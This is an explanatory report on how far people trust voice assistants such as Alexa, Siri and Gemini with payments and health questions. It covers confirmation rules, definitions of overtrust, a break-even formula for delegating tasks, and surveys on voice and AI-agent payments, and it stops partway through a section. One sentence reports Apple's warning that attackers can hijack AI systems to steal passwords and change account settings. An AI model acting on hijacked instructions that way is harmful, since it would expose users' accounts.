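# Trust in voice assistants for payments, health and other high-stakes tasks

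## Voice assistants, high-stakes tasks and the meaning of overtrust

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on consumers' spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google's Gemini and the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT are among the best known. For years people used assistants mostly for music, timers, weather reports and lights, where a mistake means repeating a request and losing a few seconds. More recently the companies have rebuilt their assistants around large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and connected them to shops, booking services and payment cards. Assistants can now spend users' money, and people also ask them about symptoms and medicines.

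People can trust a voice assistant too much or too little. Someone who trusts it too much may pay the wrong person or take the wrong dose, while someone who trusts it too little keeps doing tasks by hand that the software would have done well. Surveys mostly record what people believe or say they would do, and company logs record what they do. Neither shows how often the assistant gets a task right or who bears the consequences when it gets one wrong, so they are not enough to tell overtrust from undertrust.

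### From "send Anna 200 dollars" to a payment

Suppose someone tells a smart speaker to "send Anna 200 dollars". In the conventional design, separate programs handle activation, speech recognition, interpretation, action and the spoken reply in sequence, and each can fail in its own way.

According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the user activates a hands-free device such as the Echo speaker by saying a wake word like "Alexa" or "Computer". On some other devices, the user presses a button. The device then sends a recording of the request to Amazon's cloud. A missed wake word is a nuisance, but a false activation is worse because the device may pick up a word from the television and then process a sentence that nobody meant as an order. A wake word also does not identify the speaker, since a child or a guest can say "Alexa" as easily as the account holder.

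Speech recognition turns the recording into text. Names and numbers are the dangerous part of a payment order because the rest of the sentence gives little help in guessing them. No later program will reject "Send Hannah 200 dollars" as nonsense if the speaker said a different name, or an order for fifteen dollars if the speaker said fifty.

At the interpretation stage, software converts the text into an instruction with a payee, an amount and an account to draw on. A perfect transcript can still produce a wrong instruction if the contact list holds two Annas. Amazon's *Functional Requirements*, a set of rules for outside companies that offer services ("add-ons") through Alexa, warns developers about such failures, including pronouns matched to the wrong entity and search filters that the service silently ignores. The add-on must ask which entity the customer means when a request fits several,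 and must leave the other details of an order unchanged when the customer corrects one.

The assistant then calls a tool, meaning that it sends the instruction to another piece of software, here a payment service. Researchers call a voice system that completes tasks in this way a voice agent, and most benchmarks test systems of that type. Even if the instruction is correct, the payment may run twice, or the service may charge a different amount from the one it quoted. A person who hears nothing for several seconds may well repeat the order. Amazon therefore requires add-ons to speak an interim message when a tool is slow, detect duplicate transactions, and check the amount against the quote when charging the customer.

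This step usually involves more than one company, so when something goes wrong, the company that took the order may not be the one that took the payment. Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+* describes a purchase by a customer who has a card on file with the shop. Alexa+ (the new, language-model version of Alexa) fetches a list of saved cards, showing only the brand and last four digits. The customer picks one, Alexa+ passes that card's identifier to the shop's checkout system, and the shop charges the card. Amazon says it does not initiate the charge and is not the merchant of record, the party legally responsible for the sale.

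The spoken reply can itself be wrong. An assistant may announce a transfer that never went through, or say one amount while the screen shows another, a mismatch that Amazon forbids. A person who was half listening to "I sent Hannah 200 dollars" also has nothing to reread, which is a good reason for Amazon to require a written receipt after each payment.

Small error rates add up across the five stages. If each stage worked 99% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole order would come out right about 95% of the time (0.99 to the fifth power). The usual remedy is read-back, in which the assistant repeats what it understood and waits for a yes before acting. On devices without a screen, Amazon requires add-ons to read back all key details and get an explicit "yes" before any commitment. Read-back comes between interpretation and action, so it can expose a wrong name or amount but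 cannot prevent a payment from later running twice. The question "Send 200 dollars to Anna?" also doesn't tell a user with two contacts named Anna which one will get the money. Experiments can measure how many errors people catch this way.

In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in audio and produces audio without needing a written transcript in between. A recent example is Dessa, from the payments company Block. PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026) reported in October that Dessa processes speech directly and can listen while speaking. The article also reported that Block had published no accuracy, latency or benchmark figures, and that only safety researchers and people on a waitlist could get access.

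A single model that works directly on audio has advantages for payments. It can use hesitation and emphasis, which a transcript loses, and if it listens while it talks, the user can interrupt as soon as they hear a mistake. But a transcript helps an engineer investigate a wrong payment. In a chain, the engineer can compare the recording with the text and the text with the instruction to find the stage where "Anna" became "Hannah". A single model can still confuse the two names, because it must still produce an instruction with a payee and an amount in the fixed format a payment system needs, but there is less to inspect between the sound and the instruction. Block's other voice product keeps conversation and payment separate. Its Square ordering kiosk turns speech into restaurant orders but takes payment by conventional methods, PYMNTS noted, and Block had announced no integration with Dessa.

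### What the assistants can do with money and health

On Alexa+, spending money mostly means shopping. Amazon (2025), in an article updated in July 2026, lists groceries from Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods, food delivery through Grubhub and Uber Eats, and restaurant reservations. Alexa+ is available to every customer in the United States and Canada, and is in early access in eight other countries, including the UK, Germany and Brazil. The article also describes Alexa+ finding a repair service on the web, arranging for someone to fix an oven and reporting back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". That wording is unremarkable in advertising, but it would be bad advice about a payment, as the arithmetic below shows.

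In the US, Alexa can also buy an item on the spot when its price drops, or automatically at a price the customer has set. Amazon says its Buy for Me feature completes purchases at other retailers with the customer's main address and credit card. In July, Amazon opened a preview that lets outside businesses take payment from the card saved in a customer's Amazon account (*Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences*, 2026). Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit were among the companies planning to use it this year.

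Amazon's *Policy Requirements* sets tighter rules for transfers. A financial add-on must ask for a four-digit voice PIN for sensitive functions, block new payees, and confirm every transaction both by voice and in writing. A bank's add-on could therefore send Anna $200 only if the customer had already set her up as a payee. An outside shop must get a spoken confirmation and a four-digit code for any purchase over $100, and confirm it in writing. For the customer's own voice purchasing on Alexa, however, the code is an optional setting in the app, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*.

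Siri comes closest to the example. Apple tells app developers that users can pay bills or send money to other people through Siri, and that the system automatically asks them to unlock the device when it processes a payment. For Apple Cash, Apple's person-to-person payment service, MacRumors' *How to Use Apple Cash on iPhone and iPad* gives the full sequence: the user says "Send $1 to Eric", unlocks the phone with a face or fingerprint, taps "Send", and double-clicks the side button. Apple also has users confirm payments started in Messages with their face, fingerprint or passcode. Users can therefore request a payment by voice but not authorise it, so a cook with flour on both hands could start an Apple Cash payment but not finish it.

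Apple (2026) presented the newer Siri AI in June as an assistant that draws on the user's messages, emails and photos and takes actions across apps. It arrived with iOS 27. Kanchwala (2026), in *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27*, gave the release date as 14 September and added that the advanced Siri features need newer devices. Siri AI was delayed in the European Union. In explaining the delay, Apple (2026) warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and change account settings without the user's consent. Apple had a commercial reason to stress this danger, because it was in a dispute with the European Commission over giving rival assistants the same access to its devices. But the danger comes from what such assistants can do, whichever company makes them.

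The health functions Amazon lists for Echo speakers are more modest and consist of appointments, reminders, exercise routines and sleep sounds. Amazon's Health AI explains lab results, gives guidance on symptoms, books visits and renews prescriptions, but Amazon presents it as part of the app for One Medical, its chain of clinics. Customers can consent to let it use their medical records, according to The Next Web (2026). These descriptions do not establish that an Echo speaker can do the same things by voice. Amazon requires outside health add-ons for Alexa+ to name a medical source and include a disclaimer, and it accepts drug-dosage content only from developers with a documented link to the manufacturer.

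However, these rules apply only to add-ons, and an assistant can give a spoken answer without one. Gemini and ChatGPT's voice mode will handle a question about a medicine much as they handle one about history. A money transfer requires a bank, a payee and usually a PIN or a fingerprint, but an assistant can answer a question about a dose just by speaking, and the person then acts on the answer.

### Which tasks are high-stakes

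A high-stakes task is one in which an error can cause serious loss or injury and is hard to notice or undo. Both conditions are necessary. If an assistant puts a $3,000 laptop into a shopping cart by mistake, the task doesn't qualify, because the customer sees the laptop and deletes it before paying. A mistaken two-dollar payment to a stranger doesn't qualify either, since the loss is small even though the money may be impossible to recover.

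A song is the easy case. The wrong one announces itself within seconds, one word stops it, and no harm follows.

A text to a colleague is harder to classify, because the stakes depend on what it says and who could receive it. "Running ten minutes late" does no damage even when it goes to the wrong person. A complaint about the boss, sent to the boss, might get someone fired, and deleting it after the boss has read it doesn't help. The user can easily check a text before sending it, at least if the assistant reads out both the message and the recipient.

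The 200-dollar transfer counts as high-stakes for most people. The severity of a mistake depends on the sender's bank balance, and its reversibility depends on whether the wrong recipient returns the money. The sender can easily check the transfer beforehand because they know who should get the money and how much. Afterwards, a mistake may go unnoticed until Anna asks where her money is.

A drug dose is the clearest case. A wrong dose can injure or kill, and nobody can reliably reverse it once the patient has swallowed it. It is also harder to check than the transfer, because the person asked for the dose without knowing the answer, and this matters for every safeguard. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child of 14 kilos, a read-back can confirm the drug and the weight, but not whether the dose given in the answer is right. The parent can only check that against another source,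 such as the package leaflet or a pharmacist.

Amazon uses more mechanical criteria. It gives payment, cancellation and deletion as examples of "high-consequence action", and the $100 limit for outside shops is based on the amount. Rules like these are simple to enforce and cover the transfer, but not the text to the boss.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

The vocabulary of overtrust comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories, and none of the founding work concerns voice assistants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three kinds of behaviour toward automation. *Use* is choosing to switch it on or off, *misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not intervene as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash.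 After a navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the vessel drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

What people feel about the machine is a separate matter, and there are two competing definitions of trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Someone who trusts in this sense counts on the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can check what that party does or control it. Mayer and colleagues distinguish this willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. Lee and See place trust before that willingness, defining it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve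 an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine.

The two definitions differ when the amount of money changes. A woman who believes her assistant nearly always gets the payee right might let it send 20 dollars but refuse to let it send 2,000. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, she trusts it with the smaller payment but not the larger one. Under Lee and See's, her trust is the same for both payments, but the larger one carries more risk. *Trust Us*, a paper written to reconcile the two definitions, states that a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and that the result is trust as an intention.

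For voice assistants, it is more useful to define trust as an attitude than as an intention or a behaviour. Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, and their definition applies to a party that the truster sees as acting with volition, which is an odd requirement for a voice assistant. Lee and See also point out that if trust means an intention or a behaviour, its effect is hard to separate from that of workload or self-confidence. Trust here therefore means a person's attitude that the assistant will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer or letting it act. Surveys that ask what people would allow an assistant to do measure stated willingness, which differs from both because it is an intention formed about an imagined risk.

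Edwards and Sanoubari (2019) compared earlier studies in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research* and found that some users who talk about trusting an assistant mean its competence, while others mean what the company does with their data. Someone can be sure that Alexa will order the right detergent and still object to Amazon keeping the recording. A question like "do you trust your voice assistant?" does not distinguish between these meanings. Desai, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) wrote in *CUI@CHI 2024*, a workshop proposal on conversational interfaces, that the field still had no generally accepted definition of trust. They also named finance and health as the domains where overreliance on spoken advice could do the most damage.

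An assistant's reliability is how often it is right on a given kind of task under given conditions. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but in everyday speech distrust can be deserved. Calibrated trust rises and falls with reliability from task to task. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below.

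Overtrust is hard to measure because reliability is a percentage, while most surveys measure trust with answers like "somewhat" or "a great deal". No one can say whether "a great deal" is higher or lower than 97%. To show overtrust, a researcher needs the person's own estimate of the success rate, or a decision that makes sense only at a particular rate. Many claims that people overtrust their assistants have neither kind of evidence.

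Lee and See also describe the functional specificity of trust, which is high when trust follows the abilities of particular functions and low when one general impression covers the whole system. Voice assistants seem especially likely to produce a general impression, because they play songs, set timers, order groceries and answer questions about ibuprofen in the same pleasant voice. Most of a user's experience comes from the songs and timers, and trust earned there can easily extend to tasks the user has never seen the assistant perform. Trust can also carry over from one setting to another, even though an assistant that works well in a quiet bedroom may do worse next to an extractor fan.

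Overtrust is also different from having a trusting nature. Mayer and colleagues describe people who show "blind trust", repeatedly trusting where most others would see no grounds for it, but Lee and See report evidence that people with a high general propensity to trust are no more gullible than others. In one automation experiment they cite, when the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for the rest. One experiment on monitoring a machine does not settle how people treat Siri, but it is enough to show that a personality test cannot replace comparing a person's trust with the machine's reliability.

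Two difficult cases test whether these definitions hold up. In the first, a father with a crying baby on one arm thinks his assistant is bad with names, but he tells it to pay the babysitter anyway because he cannot reach his phone. He relies on the assistant without trusting it, though in a company's usage log he would look the same as an enthusiast. Mayer and colleagues allow for this, noting that people may cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. Lee and See include effort and shortage of time among the factors that affect whether an attitude leads to action. The father may be relying too much, but he does not overtrust. He already knows that the assistant makes mistakes, so a warning would add nothing, but a faster way to check the payee might help him.

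Suppose a woman believes her assistant never errs about medicines. She asks it for a dose, gets the right one and takes it without harm. If the assistant answers such questions correctly 80% of the time, she still overtrusted it, because overtrust depends on how her belief compares with the assistant's success rate, not on the outcome of one question. Each correct answer also makes the problem worse by reinforcing her mistaken belief.

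### When handing over a task pays

Whether someone trusts an assistant too much and whether they should let it do a particular job are separate questions. The latter has a simple answer in decision theory. Let B be the benefit if the assistant gets the task right, measured against doing it by hand, and L the loss if it gets it wrong. If p is the success rate, handing the task over brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)L. It pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

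p > L / (B + L).

When someone requests a song, the annoyance of hearing the wrong one (L) is about equal to the convenience of not having to look for it (B), so the assistant needs to be right just over half the time. For the transfer to Anna, suppose the convenience is worth 50 cents and an error loses the full $200. The threshold is then 200 / 200.5, or about 99.75%, so the assistant may get at most one transfer in 401 wrong.

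Read-back lowers the success rate at which the assistant is worth using. Suppose its short question takes time and patience worth 10 cents on every transfer and catches 90% of errors before any money moves. Suppose also that a caught error brings no benefit and no further loss, because the user then pays by hand. Only a tenth of errors now cost $200, so the average loss per error is $20, and the condition is 0.50p − 20(1 − p) − 0.10 > 0. The threshold falls to 20.1 / 20.5, or about 98%, which allows the assistant to fail about once in 51 attempts instead of once in 401.

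The table shows how far the result moves with the inputs. All the dollar values are illustrations.

| Case | Benefit if right | Loss if wrong | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | equal to the loss | equal to the benefit | 50% |
| Transfer, no check | $0.50 | $200 | 99.75% |
| Transfer with read-back | $0.50, less $0.10 for the check | $200, for one error in ten | 98.0% |
| Transfer, hands full | $2 | $200 | 99.0% |
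| Transfer by someone who finds typing very hard | $20 | $200 | 90.9% |
| Transfer that the recipient will return | $0.50 | $5 of trouble | 90.9% |

The marks of a high-stakes task all enter this calculation. L depends on how severe an error is, and is smaller if the error can be reversed. Ease of checking determines how many errors a read-back catches and how much effort it takes. The father with the baby has only a slightly better case for using the assistant than someone with both hands free, because quadrupling the benefit lowers his threshold by less than one percentage point. The case is far stronger for a person who can hardly type.

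More checking is not always better. A read-back that cost 50 cents would cancel the entire benefit of delegating, which is why people don't want to confirm every song. Even on the $200 transfer, the 10-cent question is no longer worth asking once the assistant is right more than about 99.94% of the time.

The formula assumes only two outcomes, complete success and complete loss. It treats $200 as twenty times as bad as $10, but for someone whose rent is due it may be much worse than that, and such a person should demand a higher success rate. It also assumes that p is known for this task in these conditions. L is the user's own loss, so a refund from the bank would lower the user's threshold without reducing the total loss. The 90% figure for read-back is another assumption, and a person who says yes out of habit will catch far fewer errors.

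It also assumes that the person would make no mistakes by hand. If people send one transfer in 200 to the wrong place, at the same loss, the accuracy an unchecked assistant needs drops from 99.75% to about 99.25%. This assumption matters most with medicines. If we crudely value an injury at $10,000 and the convenience of asking aloud at $1, the assistant needs to be right 99.99% of the time to compete with a parent who reads the leaflet correctly. It needs to be right only about 90% of the time to compete with a parent who has lost the leaflet and would guess wrong one time in ten. Much of the disagreement over whether people should ask machines about their health is about which of these parents one has in mind.

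Overtrust does harm when an assistant's success rate is below the threshold for delegating a task but the user believes it is above. Suppose an assistant completes 97% of transfers correctly and its owner believes the figure is 99.9%. The same error would be harmless for songs, where the threshold is 50% and both figures are far above it. For unchecked transfers the threshold is 99.75%, so the owner delegates them and loses about $5.50 on average each time. An owner with calibrated trust would believe the rate was 97% and keep making transfers by hand. Undertrust costs less in this example. A user who thinks the rate is 90% when it is 99.9% gives up about 30 cents per transfer by refusing to delegate.

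Overtrust is the more expensive mistake, and experience will not easily correct it. If an assistant gets 98% of transfers right and errors are independent, about two in three users will see no errors in their first twenty transfers. Someone would need about 1,200 correct transfers in a row, or 23 years at one a week, to conclude with 95% confidence from personal use alone that an assistant meets the 99.75% threshold.

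## How willing people are to let a voice assistant handle money

In 2019, just over half of US consumers said they were comfortable making small purchases by voice, but only one in five liked the idea of booking a flight or a holiday that way. More recent surveys mostly concern AI agents, meaning software that shops or pays on a person's behalf, and don't specify whether the person types or speaks. Most people would let such an agent compare prices, but only a minority would let it pay. The size of that minority depends heavily on how the question is worded, and companies that sell payment services paid for many of the surveys.

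Comfort, conditional willingness and actual use also differ. A man may feel comfortable with the idea of paying a parking fine by voice, agree to do it only if his bank promises to refund mistakes, and never have tried it. Depending on the question, a pollster could count him as a supporter, a sceptic or a non-user.

### The first surveys about paying by voice

The earliest surveys mainly measured curiosity. In April 2017 the credit bureau Experian and the research firm Creative Strategies asked consumers about banking through assistants such as Siri and Alexa. According to American Banker's *Consumers speak up on voice-controlled payments, banking*, 52% were interested in checking a balance, 47% in sending money to another person and 44% in paying bills.

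The most detailed early results are in *Over half of consumers would use voice to pay* (2019), from the payments company Paysafe. It commissioned a survey of 6,197 consumers in the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, Austria and Bulgaria in the second quarter of 2019, and reported that 57% would use voice technology such as Alexa to pay for low-value goods and services, but only 18% would be happy to pay for flights or a holiday by voice. Digital Transactions' *A Survey Exposes Consumers’ Ambivalence on Voice-Activated Payments* gives similar figures for the 1,042 Americans in the sample, with slightly more than half accepting small purchases and 20% accepting flights or a holiday.

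Paysafe's estimate of how many people would buy clothes by voice depends on how the question was worded. Asked how comfortable they would be ordering and paying through a system like Alexa, 44% of respondents accepted a one-off payment or transfer, such as for clothing. Asked whether they would be happy to authorise a payment by voice recognition with no password, 24% accepted it for clothing and fashion accessories. For groceries, the same change of wording lowered the figure from 39% to 31%. The missing password probably explains much of the drop, since 81% of respondents felt most comfortable when a payment included one.

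The 57% is harder to trace, because the highest figure in either of Paysafe's lists is 47%, for paying for entertainment such as a film. The 57% may count everyone who accepted at least one cheap purchase.

People were less willing to buy by voice as purchases became more expensive. Without a password, 35% would order lunch, 29% would pay for a taxi, 18% would book flights and 17% would buy furniture or domestic appliances. This fits the formula for delegation, since an error costs more when the purchase does. But price can't be the whole explanation, because only 23% would buy household goods such as toilet paper in bulk, slightly fewer than would buy tickets to sports and other events. Flights also involve dates, fares and baggage rules that are easier to compare on a screen. Paysafe didn't specify any sums, so its survey can't isolate the effect of the amount. A pollster could do that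 by asking one group about a $20 ticket and another about a $2,000 ticket from the same seller.

### How many people have paid by voice

Actual use was lower, though estimates vary widely. Business Insider reported that 8% of Americans in a 2017 survey had shopped, paid a bill or transferred money to a friend by voice. In January 2019 the polling company Kantar surveyed 1,050 adults in the US, 1,046 in the UK and 1,022 in Australia for TNS, a company that provides payment networks. Of those who owned a voice assistant, 26% had used it to make a payment. The same year, Forrester's *Getting Consumers Beyond Simple Tasks On Smart Speakers Is Challenging* reported that 5% of US smart-speaker users ordered or reordered products with the device, while 65% checked the weather.

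These numbers describe different groups and activities. Someone who bought a single film through a phone's assistant would count toward TNS's 26%, but not as a person who orders products through a smart speaker. Speedpay, a bill-payment service, surveyed at least 3,000 US adults who handled two or more household payments a month. PaymentsJournal reported that 11.1% of them used a voice assistant to buy things online and 7.4% to make a credit card payment.

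PYMNTS's *How Consumers Want to Live in the Voice Economy* (2023) gives the fullest account of what Americans had done by voice. PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers payments, surveyed 2,939 US consumers in March 2023. Over the previous twelve months, 38% had watched television or played music by voice, 18% had ordered groceries and 16% had transferred money. Speech Technology's *With Voice, Consumers Struggle to Balance Convenience with Trust* added that 21% had paid for purchases and 9% had applied for a mortgage or other loan. The survey recorded tasks that people had carried out, although the article, and PYMNTS in places, presented the percentages as measures of comfort. Someone comfortable with applying for a loan by voice would still have answered no if they hadn't needed one that year.

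Reports of the survey also disagree about how many people opened a bank account by voice. The correct figure is 11%, as given in the original. PYMNTS's *Preparing for a Voice Commerce Future*, a later article on the same data, gives 16%, which matches the original's figure for transferring money, so the later article probably attached it to the wrong task.

The 11% figure for opening a bank account looks high for Siri or Alexa, and most of these people probably did not use either assistant to do it. PYMNTS counted calls to a company's automated phone menu as voice technology. It reported that, of the consumers who wanted to open or close an account by voice, 37% used the technology to call the bank and 58% used the bank's voice menu to hear their options. The 16% who transferred money may also include people who spoke to a bank's phone line, so both figures are best read as upper limits for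 voice assistants.

With that reservation, financial use was not rare. PYMNTS divided consumers into four groups by how much they used voice. Weighted by group size, its figures imply that about 34% of all consumers had completed at least one financial task by voice. The share was 93% among the heaviest users and 22% among the lightest. Use also varied with age. PYMNTS's *Thirty Percent of US Millennials Use a Voice Assistant to Pay Bills* reported that 30% of millennials had paid recurring bills by voice in the past year.

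Earlier surveys show how much intentions exceeded use. In an undated PYMNTS survey of nearly 3,000 consumers, 39% said they would take their business to a company that let them transfer money by voice. Amazon Pay's *Embrace voice as an integral part of your commerce strategy* reports what consumers said in 2019 they were likely to do by voice within three years. That period ended shortly before PYMNTS asked what people had actually done.

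| Task | Interested or comfortable | Likely to do it within three years (Amazon Pay, 2019) | Did it in the past year (PYMNTS survey, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money | 47% (American Banker, 2017) | 22%, including receiving money | 16% |
| Buy something | 57%, low-value only (Paysafe, 2019) | 30% | 21% |
| Buy groceries | 39% (Paysafe, 2019) | no figure | 18% |

The table allows only a rough comparison because the samples differ, and Paysafe's covers six countries. But people's plans came much closer to their later behaviour than their interest or comfort did. Industry forecasts were also too high. In 2017 Business Insider expected the number of Americans paying by voice to quadruple within five years, to about a third of consumers. In 2023, only 21% bought something by voice, though the 2017 question had also included transfers and bills.

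### A voice payment function that Google withdrew

All these figures on use come from what people remember doing. A company's decision to drop a function is closer to behavioural evidence, because the company can see how often customers use it. Some banks let customers do part of their banking by voice years before language models improved the assistants. According to Speech Technology's *Market Spotlight on Financial Services*, ING introduced a voice interface in its banking app in 2014, Capital One became available through Alexa in 2016 and Barclays through Siri in 2017.

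In January 2024 Google removed several functions from Google Assistant, including sending payments by voice, making reservations and posting to social media. Dukellis (2024), in *Changes we’re making to Google Assistant*, described the removed functions as "underutilized" and said that Google wanted to concentrate on quality and reliability. Users can still ask the Assistant to open an app and then make the payment by hand.

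Dukellis put the number of people using the Assistant in the hundreds of millions, so lack of an audience was not the problem. But he published no usage figures for the function, and low use has several possible explanations. Some people may never have discovered it. Forrester had pointed out in 2019 that a company had to persuade people to find and install its "voice app" before they could use its services on a smart speaker. A function that people rarely use may also cost more to maintain than it is worth, especially when it moves money. Amazon, by contrast, has been adding payment functions to Alexa+.

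### What people would let an AI agent do

Enthusiasm for voice assistants had cooled by 2024. PYMNTS surveyed 2,721 US consumers that June for *GenAI and Voice Assistants* (2024), and 60% of them used voice assistants. The share who believed that these assistants would become as smart and reliable as humans had fallen to 60%, from 73% in March 2023. The text of PYMNTS's 2023 report gave the earlier figure as 61%, which would mean almost no decline, but the answers in that report's chart add up to 73%. These figures don't measure willingness to pay by voice.

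Since then, pollsters have turned to AI agents, and Visa has been their most active sponsor. Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US adults for Visa between 29 January and 6 February 2026, and Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* gives the results. In March, PYMNTS surveyed 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates for its *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned. The Harris Poll then surveyed 2,065 US adults on 26–28 May for the index announced in Visa (2026), and 72% of them had used an AI assistant.

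Forrester, which sells research to businesses, surveyed online adults in the US, the UK and Canada for *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. Forrester says the survey took place in April but doesn't give the year. The most recent American figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Has Won the Shopping Trip. Not the Wallet* (2026), published in October. The table puts answers from all five surveys in order, though none of the questions was specifically about voice.

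| What the AI would do | Share who accept it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | 58% | Chain Store Age |
| Search for and compare products | 56% | PYMNTS, March 2026 |
| Start a purchase that the person approves | 44% | PYMNTS, March 2026 |
| Complete a purchase | 38% | Chain Store Age |
| Use saved payment details | 35% | PYMNTS, March 2026 |
| Spend money autonomously without limits | 27% | Chain Store Age |
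| Buy and pay autonomously, even within preset limits | at most about 25% | Forrester |
| Handle payment transactions | 23% | Visa |
| Hold the person's payment card | 14% | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Choose the payment method for a $300 purchase with full discretion | 6% | PYMNTS, March 2026 |

The general order, with searching at the top and control of money near the bottom, is plausible and holds elsewhere. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, that consumers in European research were comfortable with AI advice but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money.

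The details are harder to reconcile. Morning Consult found that 27% of Americans would be comfortable with unlimited spending by AI, yet Forrester found that no more than a quarter of people in its three countries would accept AI spending even within limits. In the Morning Consult survey itself, 60% would not let AI spend any amount without approval. Perhaps some respondents took "comfortable" as a question about their general attitude to AI, and answered more cautiously when asked about permission.

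PYMNTS asked how much AI involvement people wanted in selecting the payment method for a $300 purchase, for instance which card to use, and 52% wanted none. This doesn't measure how many would refuse to let an agent make the purchase. It also shows little about the effect of the amount, because PYMNTS published no matching result for a $30 purchase.

PYMNTS reports a "36-point trust gap" between the 14% who would trust an AI app to hold their card and the 50% who have already made a purchase with AI's help, but these figures describe different kinds of help. Someone who asked a chatbot which kettle to buy and then paid the shop as usual belongs in the 50%, and never had a reason to give the chatbot a card.

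Questions about interest produce the highest numbers. PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026) surveyed 2,299 US adults in November and December 2025 and found that 66% were at least somewhat interested in an AI assistant that would manage their bills. Among interested consumers, 49% would delegate both routine purchases and large ones that need research. Like the 2017 finding that 47% were interested in sending money by voice, these results should be read with caution.

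### Approval, spending caps and a bank's name

People are more willing to let an AI help choose how they pay if they can approve the choice. In PYMNTS's March survey, 25% would accept an AI's recommendation of a payment method for the $300 purchase if they could approve it, about four times as many as would give the AI full discretion. When PYMNTS asked which conditions would make people comfortable with autonomous agents, 40% chose human support if something went wrong, 37% chose approval before any purchase, and 28% each chose the ability to set spending limits and clear liability for mistakes.

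Such a list shows what people ask for, but not how many would change their minds if they got it. People who already trust the agent may tick "spending limits" because limits seem sensible, and people who would refuse regardless may tick it too. To measure the effect of a cap, a pollster would need to ask two similar groups the same question, including the cap for only one of them. A cap reduces the worst possible loss but doesn't make the agent less likely to buy the wrong thing. Forrester's result suggests that the effect of a cap on willingness may be small, since three-quarters of its respondents were uncomfortable even with limits and rules set in advance.

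Only 22% of PYMNTS's respondents said they would let an agent order automatically if they had 24 hours to cancel, even though that would make an error reversible. This was still the most popular of the eleven conditions, which also included price drops and free returns. PYMNTS concluded that 61% of consumers were ready to let agents buy things given the right safeguards and benefits. No single condition came close to persuading that many, so a shop that offered one or two of them should expect far fewer takers.

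The effect of a bank's or card network's name on trust is disputed. In the Harris Poll, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payment transactions on their behalf, while 61% said they would trust Visa to handle agentic transactions. Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, writes in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* that trust "jumps to 61%" when Visa secures the transaction. The poll doesn't support so strong a reading, because it compared trust in a type of software with trust in a company whose cards people have used for decades. Someone could trust Visa to process a payment correctly and still expect the AI to order the wrong item.

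Visa's other poll came closer to testing the combination. According to Chain Store Age, 28% of respondents trusted independent AI agents, 35% trusted AI enabled by a payment network and 36% trusted AI backed by a bank. By this measure, a familiar name adds seven or eight percentage points of trust instead of 38. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because about 1,030 people answered the Harris question for each brand, giving a margin of about three points either way.

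Some survey sponsors benefit from showing that people are reluctant to let AI handle money. A company that sells payment security benefits if few people would trust AI alone but many would trust it with the company's product. TNS reported that security concerns would stop 74% of people from paying by voice assistant, and in the same release promoted its service for protecting card details.

People who use smart speakers may trust AI companies more than other people do. In the PYMNTS survey from late 2025, 33% of people who relied on assistants in devices such as Amazon's Echo said they would trust a generative AI platform to provide an agentic assistant. Among people who still worked without AI, only 3% said this, while 26% chose their bank. The agent surveys have no closer data on voice users, and this result cannot show whether using a speaker increases trust or whether more trusting people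 are more likely to buy one.

### Differences between countries

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where people are unusually reluctant. In PYMNTS's March survey, 31% of Americans said they would never let an agent order automatically, compared with 12% of Brazilians and 9% of people in the UAE. PYMNTS attributes the difference to how far each country has adopted digital shopping.

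A larger survey in Asia and the Pacific casts doubt on that explanation. YouGov surveyed 14,764 consumers in 14 markets for Visa and found that 74% already used AI to discover products, according to CRN Asia's *Trust gap widens as APAC consumers embrace AI shopping*. But eCommerceNews Australia reported that openness to using AI for online purchases was 42% in India and Vietnam and only 14% in Singapore and Japan, both advanced digital economies. Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* reports that 32% of consumers across the region were reluctant to share personal or payment information with AI systems.

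The 42% measures openness to buying with AI, which people can do by typing, so it is not evidence that people in India habitually pay by voice. India is an obvious place to look for that habit because people there routinely send money by phone through UPI, the country's instant payment system. But they can use UPI without AI, so the 42% doesn't measure those payments either.

### Why people say no

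A low figure for willingness to let a voice assistant handle money can mean that people expect it to make mistakes, fear thieves, or have no use for the service. Only the first reason is a judgement about reliability, so people who decline because they find it easier to tap a screen are not trusting the assistant too little.

The best evidence on the balance between these reasons comes from the 2023 PYMNTS survey, although it concerns voice technology in general and not payments. PYMNTS asked 1,195 people who had not used voice on a connected device in the past year for their most important reason. Grouped by type, the answers come out as follows:

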